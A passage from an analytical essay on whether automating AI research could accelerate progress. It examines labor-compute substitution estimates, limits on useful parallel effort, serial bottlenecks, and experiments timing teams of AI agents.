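| 1 | × 3.2 | × 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.87 | × 2.9 | × 6.7 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
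| 0.5 | × 1.8 | × 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who ignored computing would take the 0.26 in the fourth row for heavy duplication, although the researchers never duplicate anything. The same field would have a measured exponent of 1 if computing grew in step with staff. An estimate of λ from a period when both inputs grew will therefore overstate the effect of adding labor alone. (The AI Futures Model's default is the σ of 0.87, which makes the two inputs slight complements.)

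If staff and computing are complements, the slow-corporations argument fails. If σ is 0.5 and λ is 0.4 for the number of workers, SlowCorp is 48 times slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp is only twice as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland's challenge to explain the asymmetry can then be answered by the fact that companies have chosen their staff and computing to suit each other, so a large change in one without the other moves them away from a good balance. Greenblatt replies to this kind of point that the computing used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without either input becoming useless. But that growth was gradual and staff grew too, so it is weaker evidence about a sudden increase in one input.

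Whether AI progress could run away with a fixed number of chips also depends on whether labor can replace computing. Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, λ must exceed β when σ is above 1, and λ times the weight on labor must exceed β when σ equals 1. When σ is below 1, β must be negative, which would mean that algorithms get easier to improve as they advance. A constant staff of human researchers could then start an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

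### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If firms responded by buying far more computing per employee, computing and labor are probably substitutes.

The baseline version gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). The second version counts the experiments a firm can run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing got cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments.

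The same 27 observations imply that a company with 100 times the labor would be anywhere from no faster to 35 times as fast, before any discount for duplication, depending on the specification. The difference between the two specifications is much larger than the whole disagreement about λ.

The second estimate is also weaker than its standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. As a result, training computing appears on both sides of their regression and cancels out. This leaves only the relation between headcount and relative wages at a given level of training computing, which contains no information about the number of experiments. The assumption fixes that number, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

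The one-third figure came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. An error in this ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The baseline may also overstate how interchangeable the inputs are, since firms may have bought more computing because larger models worked better, not because chips were cheap.

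### Why the newer models do not settle λ

When AI systems do the research, better software produces more researchers, who produce better software. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends mainly on the ratio of λ to β, adjusted for the role of computing. For a given ratio, λ also affects how quickly the pace changes. In Forethought's central case, the ratio, including the weight on labor, is 1.2, and each doubling of software takes 3.4% less time than the one before. If the combined exponent on labor were 0.6 instead of 0.3 at the same ratio, each doubling would take 6.7% less time.

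The ratio is easier to estimate, so most of these papers concentrate on it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares growth in software with growth in the research effort behind it, and concludes that the feedback loop is probably strong enough to accelerate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, states that the data identify λ only in combination with other parameters.

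Tadepalli's main objection to the earlier models is that they imply enough freshman computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Discounting parallel work more heavily, by lowering λ, only raises the number of students required. He instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work that each unit of computing does on them.

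If AI can do a share a of the tasks, unlimited copies can raise research output by at most a factor of

(1/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. A laboratory that automates half of its tasks could then multiply its research effort by at most 5.9, however many copies it runs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures labor in a way that corresponds to a σ of 0. Automating half of the tasks then only doubles the effective workforce, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100, before diminishing returns. In most of METR's 40 sample runs, automation reaches 99% by the early to mid-2030s.

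In Tadepalli's model, a runaway acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to grow fast enough. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52), compared with a threshold of 1. His estimate for capability is 3.45. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he says this is not the probability of a runaway acceleration.

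The 1.07 figure comes from comparing growth in efficiency with growth in staff, and Tadepalli deliberately leaves out computing for experiments. If that computing grew as fast as staff and accounts for half the efficiency growth, the return to labor alone is about 0.53, well below the threshold. The problem Whitfill and Wu raised therefore remains.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and reach a less favorable result. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark scores, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic staff had estimated that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high, implies a gain of only 9% per point. They expect the effect of each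 point to grow, however.

The same paper gives a rough way to measure the effect of extra staff. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on each input equals that input's weight in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. With that weight, 1% more staff would raise the pace of progress by λ/3 percent, or 0.2% if λ is 0.6. The method assumes that companies know their own returns, but the oil and gas projects showed how far real firms can be from the cheapest plan.

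### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much their own systems help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers agent use, code, experiments and a capability index. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models.

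These success rates show that agents can now supply some research labor, but not how much total effort rose, because a person may still have to find and repair the failures. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, as use of Codex, the company's coding agent, also grew. But eWeek notes that available computing grew substantially too. More computing would allow more experiments even if the agents had contributed nothing. OpenAI has also not shown that 3.1 times as much agent running time produces 3.1 times as much science.

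Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. A reader might conclude that λ is close to 0.

But a large increase in code can produce a small increase in progress for other reasons. METR (2026) considered an eightfold rise in code output, assuming that researchers spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the rest. Researchers become √8, or about 2.8, times as productive if code can partly replace other work, but only 1.8 times as productive if every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions.

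In Forethought's model, which weights labor and computing equally, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast raise the pace of software progress by a factor of 1.7. Because software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress speeds up by 34%. If the gain is instead a factor of 1.8 and resembles adding workers more than speeding them up, overall progress speeds up by 9%. Rising difficulty could easily hide either speedup on a capability index, as it may have done for chip density.

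DeepMind's report therefore puts an upper limit on the combined effect of AI on progress, but it doesn't show which factor is small. The agents may have added little effective labor, computing may have been scarce, or λ may be low. The share of code written by AI is a very poor measure of research effort, because a forecaster who counted it as extra researcher-years would have predicted an acceleration that DeepMind did not see.

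In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. This may reflect progress after the October report or a broader definition of help. He knows the work far better than any outsider, but his remark does not quantify AI's contribution or compare the actual dates of the gains with when the company would have made them without AI.

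ε is about exactly that comparison. None of the published figures gives the time to a fixed goal at two levels of effort, and the companies' staff, computing and agents all changed together. Even a well-measured speed-up would describe present amounts of AI labor. It would not show whether the ceiling on useful parallel effort that Trammell describes lies just above them.

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing. Because this is expensive, they suggest varying AI labor instead of human labor, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Asking managers is Mansfield's method from 1971. The question about doubling both would be especially informative. Suppose managers say that twice the researchers would speed up progress by 23%. That fits a λ of 0.6 with equal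 weights and a σ of 1, but it also fits a λ of 1 with scarce computing and a σ of 0.28. Doubling both inputs would speed up progress by 52% in the first case and by 100% in the second.

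## Serial steps and the limit on useful parallel effort

Any model with a constant, positive exponent λ on effort wrongly implies that enough researchers can reach any goal in any time, however short. With λ at 0.4, a goal 20 years away takes one day if effort rises 4.6-billion-fold. Lowering λ to 0.2 only raises the required increase to about 2 × 10^19-fold. Economists who studied human researchers could ignore this flaw because no field will ever hire that many people, but it matters more when software can copy the researchers.

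### A cap on useful effort

Trammell therefore adds a second input to research, which he calls parallelization technology. It consists of the tools and methods for dividing a problem into different useful tasks, carrying them out at the same time and recombining the results. The scarcer of the two inputs, researchers or parallelization technology, limits effective research effort. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more computing at once.

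A simplified version of this idea changes one term in the Jones equation:

growth rate of A = k × min(R, M)^λ × A^(−β).

M is the largest workforce that existing tools can use. The time elasticity is λ, as before, until the workforce reaches M, and 0 beyond that. Suppose a goal is 20 years away, λ is 0.5, and M is three times the present workforce. Tripling the workforce cuts the wait to 11.5 years, and adding more people doesn't shorten it further. Over a tenfold increase, ε therefore averages 0.24, although measuring it with a small increase would give 0.5.

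M can rise as technology improves, unlike a fixed minimum time. Trammell distinguishes three cases for when AI does the research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the standard models are right. If it improves more slowly than those inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

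To quantify these cases with the simplified equation, suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, because better algorithms let the same computers run more copies, and M is proportional to A^μ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the threshold between steady and accelerating growth is μ = β/λ = 0.5. In the next table, the field starts at its cap and the first doubling of technology takes a year.

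| μ | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time until the model's technology level becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 19% shorter | 5.3 years |
| 0.75 | 10% shorter | 10.1 years |
| 0.5 | The same length | Never |
| 0.25 | 11% longer | Never |

Research records probably contain little information about μ. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept ahead of the supply of researchers, so the cap rarely mattered. If he is right, past data can reveal λ below the cap but not where the cap is. In Trammell's model, Forethought's comparison of software growth with research effort could still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, if algorithms had improved more slowly than research inputs grew. But faster improvement is no longer enough to predict one.

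Tadepalli's model has a similar structure. How strongly research capacity responds to better technology eventually depends on the smaller of two numbers, one for the growth of effective computing and one for how quickly human-only tasks stop holding research back as their share shrinks. Cunningham, Trammell and colleagues also let elasticities change over time, so an acceleration that is self-sustaining now may not remain so.

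### What makes a floor

It is tempting to blame such limits on the fact that research happens in steps, but sequence alone does not create one. Suppose a project has k steps that must happen in order, and step i takes t_i years at present effort. If m times the effort shortens every step by a factor of m^λ, the total is

T = (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_k) × m^(−λ).

The whole chain has an ε of λ, like each step, and its duration falls toward zero as effort increases. The chain has a minimum duration only if at least one step does. The 40-month minimum in Nelson's fighter example came from the fixed lengths of his two stages.

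For example, suppose there are five steps of two years each and λ is 0.5. In the first of three versions, every step is fully divisible. In the second, one step includes six months that nobody can shorten. In the third, every step includes six such months.

| Effort multiple | No minimum durations, years | One step with a six-month minimum, years | All five steps with six-month minimums, years | ε in the last version |
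|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.01 |

The last version replaces P/m in T = S + P/m with P·m^(−0.5), so the divisible part shrinks more slowly as effort increases. At present effort, the three projects can't be told apart by their total length, and even with ten times the effort, the first two would take nearly the same time. If some steps could run in parallel, only the minimum times of the steps on the longest chain would count toward the project's minimum length.

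In AI research, training runs are a likely source of minimum durations. Each update to a model depends on the updates before it, so extra chips can run more experiments at once but can shorten a single experiment only so far. Trammell calls this serial depth. The choice of experiments is a second source, because researchers often cannot design the next one until they know the result of the last.

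Running every possible experiment at once would get around that, but Trammell's calculation shows that this is far from feasible. A model with ten trillion one-bit parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, goes further and treats insight itself as serial. On this view, more agents do not help with new architectures or training methods, but an AI that thinks 100 times as fast could fit a year of such work into a few days. This position is extreme because it rules out the possibility that one of ten teams thinks of something the other nine miss, which was the whole argument for parallel approaches in the 1950s.

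### Ways to raise the cap

The replies to this argument address different parts of the problem. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, each round depends on the last, and each takes at least a week of computing. The project then takes at least 20 weeks. Chips that run each experiment twice as fast would cut this minimum to 10 weeks. Better research judgment would do the same if it made half of the rounds unnecessary, and both together would cut the minimum to five weeks. Better coordination lets more agents do useful work within and between rounds, but it does not shorten the rounds.

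All three improvements are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That shortens a week-long run to about 14 minutes. But a laboratory that uses the saving to train larger models will still have long runs, so the minimum time to repeat an old result falls much faster than the minimum time to produce a new one.

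Trammell lists several reasons why AI researchers might work together better than people do. New copies start with the same knowledge, do not need years of training, and can share code and experiment logs directly. They will also presumably not leave to found competitors. He expects a large but finite one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once.

Similarity also has a drawback, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, though today they are much less varied.

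*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that improve one another's technology and an economy that pays for more research as it grows. In a simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advanced fast enough.

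This does not answer Trammell's objection, because the condition is about how many tasks AI can do, and his cap is on how many workers can do them at the same time. Even if a laboratory automated every task, it might still be unable to use a million researchers at once.

### Proposed tests

Trammell's main proposal is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, and find the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves. Every group starts from the same place, so the comparison separates wasted parallel work from the rising difficulty that makes economy-wide data hard to interpret.

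Trammell suggests the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks on one track of this contest. The best agent reached the target in 2,930 training steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. This shows that agents can do the task well enough for his test. But the experiment used only one level of effort, so we can't calculate an elasticity from it.

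In the full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell proposes a second test, which needs no new agents. Researchers would go through past improvements to NanoGPT and check whether each works without the others. If ten improvements each cut training time by 10% in any combination, ten teams could in principle have found them simultaneously. If each one helps only once the previous one is in place, the teams would have needed ten successive rounds.

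The second test can understate dependence, because two improvements may each work without the other even though nobody would have thought of the second without seeing the first.

### Agents timed to a goal

A few experiments in 2026 measured how long different numbers of agents, or different amounts of equipment, took to do the same thing. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), each coding agent had its own two-armed robot and tried to write a program that made the robot perform a task reliably. The agents copied and merged one another's successful methods. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, going from one agent and robot to eight cut the time from roughly five hours to two, which gives an ε of 0.44. For inserting pins into holes, the same increase cut the time from more than 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes, an ε of at least about 0.39.

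These figures use the number of robots as the effort rate. In the pin task, the number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) used per minute rose more than eightfold, so ε would be lower if effort were measured in tokens. Larger teams spent more of their time summarizing one another's work, and each robot spent more time idle.

The two block-pushing times are not enough to tell whether there is a floor, a minimum time that adding robots cannot reduce. A constant ε of 0.44 fits both times perfectly, and so does a fixed 1.6 hours plus 3.4 hours of work divided among the robots. With a hundred robots, the constant ε predicts 40 minutes and the fixed-time model predicts 1.6 hours. Xiao and colleagues also tested four robots, but there the predictions differ by only 17 minutes, which would be hard to detect without many repetitions.

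*AutoScientists* (2026) gives a clearer example of time that more equipment cannot shorten. The researchers kept the team of agents fixed and varied only the number of GPUs, the chips that ran their experiments. Four GPUs cut the average time per experiment by a factor of 2.18 compared with one, an ε of 0.56. The training in each experiment took only a few minutes, while the agents' reasoning and file handling took the same time whatever the number of GPUs. If the rest of the time divides perfectly among the GPUs, 28% of the single-GPU time is fixed, and unlimited GPUs would give a speedup of at most 3.6. These figures are for time per experiment rather than time to a discovery.

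*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the work had to be done in order. Teams of one to five agents each completed 20 programming subtasks, of which 18 were independent in the most parallel version and 16 depended on one another in the most serial version. The paper compared the results with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that is equivalent to T = S + P/m. For five agents, the law limits ε to 0.79 if 90% of the work is parallel, 0.32 if half is, and 0.11 if 20% is.

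The teams became faster in the predicted order but usually fell short of the limit, even on highly parallel work. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents chose their own subtasks, it was 0.88, so the typical team took longer than one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were done. Teams that chose their own subtasks failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks.

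| Experiment | Increase in effort | Effect on time | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, pushing a block | 1 to 8 agents and robots | About 5 hours to 2 | 0.44 |
| Xiao and colleagues, inserting pins | 1 to 8 agents and robots | Over 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes | At least about 0.39 |
| *AutoScientists* | 1 to 4 GPUs | Time per experiment divided by 2.18 | 0.56 |
| Mieczkowski and colleagues, assigned work | 1 to between 2 and 5 agents | Divided by 1.36 | 0.19 to 0.44 |
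| Mieczkowski and colleagues, self-organized | 1 to between 2 and 5 agents | Divided by 0.88 | −0.18 to −0.08 |

The last two rows are ranges because the medians combine different team sizes. The subtasks were known in advance, so the work was closer to a software project than to research.

### When four agents beat one by a factor of eight

Some agent experiments imply an ε above 1. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) ran agents for up to 72 hours on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with one GPU per agent, and scored each run by its percentile rank among the human entrants. In most versions of the experiment, the agents built on a shared collection of earlier solutions, but in one, every attempt started from scratch.

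| Agents | Score after 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, starting from scratch each time | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents took three hours to reach the score that one agent reached in 24. Four times the effort cut the time by a factor of eight, which gives an ε of 1.5. Each score has a standard error of nearly four points, and if the comparison were off by about five points, ε would fall to 1.

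The next doubling, from four agents to eight, saved much less time. By interpolation, eight agents needed about 22 hours to reach the score that four reached in 24, an ε of 0.15, and at 72 hours their score was slightly lower. The measurements are too noisy to establish a cap between four and eight agents, though they suggest one. The smooth curve that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to all their results puts eight agents about four points ahead of four agents at 24 hours, compared with a measured lead of 0.6. On that curve, the same doubling has an ε of about 1.1.

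The curve also shares the flaw of a constant λ. By design, its score approaches 100 as the number of agents rises, no matter how little time they have. It implies that about 130,000 agents could reach in one hour the score that eight agents reached in 72 hours, even though training a single model for one of these competitions can take hours.

The last row of the table measures something close to parallelization technology. One agent took 72 hours to score 63.5. By interpolation, eight agents took about 21 hours to reach that score when they started every attempt from scratch, and fewer than six when they built on shared solutions. With the same staff and equipment, ε is therefore about 0.6 when agents start from scratch and about 1.2 when they share solutions. Part of the gap comes from memory, because an agent that starts from scratch also loses its own earlier results.

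In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for small teams. On one machine-learning task, extending a single agent's session from six hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two cooperating agents averaged more than 52.7 in six hours, so ε was above 1.

A likely reason is that a single agent gets stuck. Once its score stops rising, more time adds almost nothing, so any improvement from a second agent looks like a very large time saving. The effect would probably be smaller for a human researcher who can step back after a bad month, or for a better agent, so these values of ε may fall as models improve.

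### A hundred agents for 12 hours

The rest of Wang and colleagues' study resembles Trammell's main test. The researchers ran up to 100 agents for 12 hours on 12 tasks, including writing fast code for GPUs, formal mathematics and finding ways to attack a web browser. Adding more independent agents soon made little difference. When the researchers kept the best result, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did. A single cooperating team did worse with 100 agents than with 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tested it. Ten separate teams of ten beat a single team of 100 on those tasks by 8% to 30%.

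The point at which more agents stop helping depends on how they are organized, as Trammell expected. Wang and colleagues' teams did worse when one agent assigned the work than when all the agents were equals. Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams worked faster with assigned tasks, but their subtasks came from a fixed list, while Wang and colleagues' agents had to find out what was worth trying. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also reports that the benefit of using a team depends on the task. Every kind of team beat a single agent by at least 57% on financial analysis, but centrally coordinated teams did 19% worse than a single agent on a test of command-line work.

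Other experiments fix the time period and measure output and waste. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled the number of agents from 10 to 20. Most models completed more tasks, but efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for one model and from 95.4% to 46.8% for another.

None of these results can be converted into ε, because the time is fixed and the score varies. Nor does a score that levels off imply that ε is low. Suppose agents work independently and their scores follow a normal distribution. The best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase adds less. But if success means scoring at least three standard deviations above the mean, the chance of success is 1.3% with ten agents, 13% with 100 and 74% with 1,000. Adding agents can therefore remain almost fully effective for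 a rare breakthrough long after the average best score has flattened.

To estimate ε, the researchers would have to record when each group first reached a given score. They would also need several goals of different difficulty, because a cap may show up only on the harder ones.

### A project that runs only once

A one-off project, however large, provides even less information about ε. Suppose 10,000 AI agents solve a famous open problem in mathematics in four days, doing about 110 agent-years of work.

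The agents compressed a century into four days only if ε is 1. The next table shows how long smaller groups would have taken under other assumptions.

| ε | 1,000 agents | 100 agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| 0.4 | 10 days | 25 days | 159 days |
| 1 | 40 days | 1.1 years | 110 years |

Every row fits the four-day result equally well. If 9,900 of the agents explored dead ends, 100 well-chosen ones might have finished almost as soon, but if the agents divided the problem efficiently, 100 would have needed more than a year.

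An elasticity describes the time to success from a given state of knowledge, so four days means something different if the agents began with a promising method that someone else had worked out.

Suppose that in a second project, 50 agents take 25 days to turn a very long human proof into a form that a computer can check. This work should be unusually easy to divide, because the agents don't have to work through the proof in order. One agent can assume an earlier result and build on it while another is still checking that result. But the human proof may contain errors, and correcting one may affect whatever depends on it.

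The two projects can't be used together to estimate an elasticity, because one searched for an unknown proof and the other checked a known one, so the difference in time reflects the kind of work as well as the number of agents. The first project had 200 times as many agents and took 16% of the time, which would give an ε of 0.35. That value is meaningless, even though it is close to several of the estimates above.

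A usable second observation would come from running the same model on the first problem again, with the same starting material but 1,000 agents. Each number of agents would need several runs, because a single search can succeed quickly by luck. The model would have to be the same because a later one may have been trained on the published solution.
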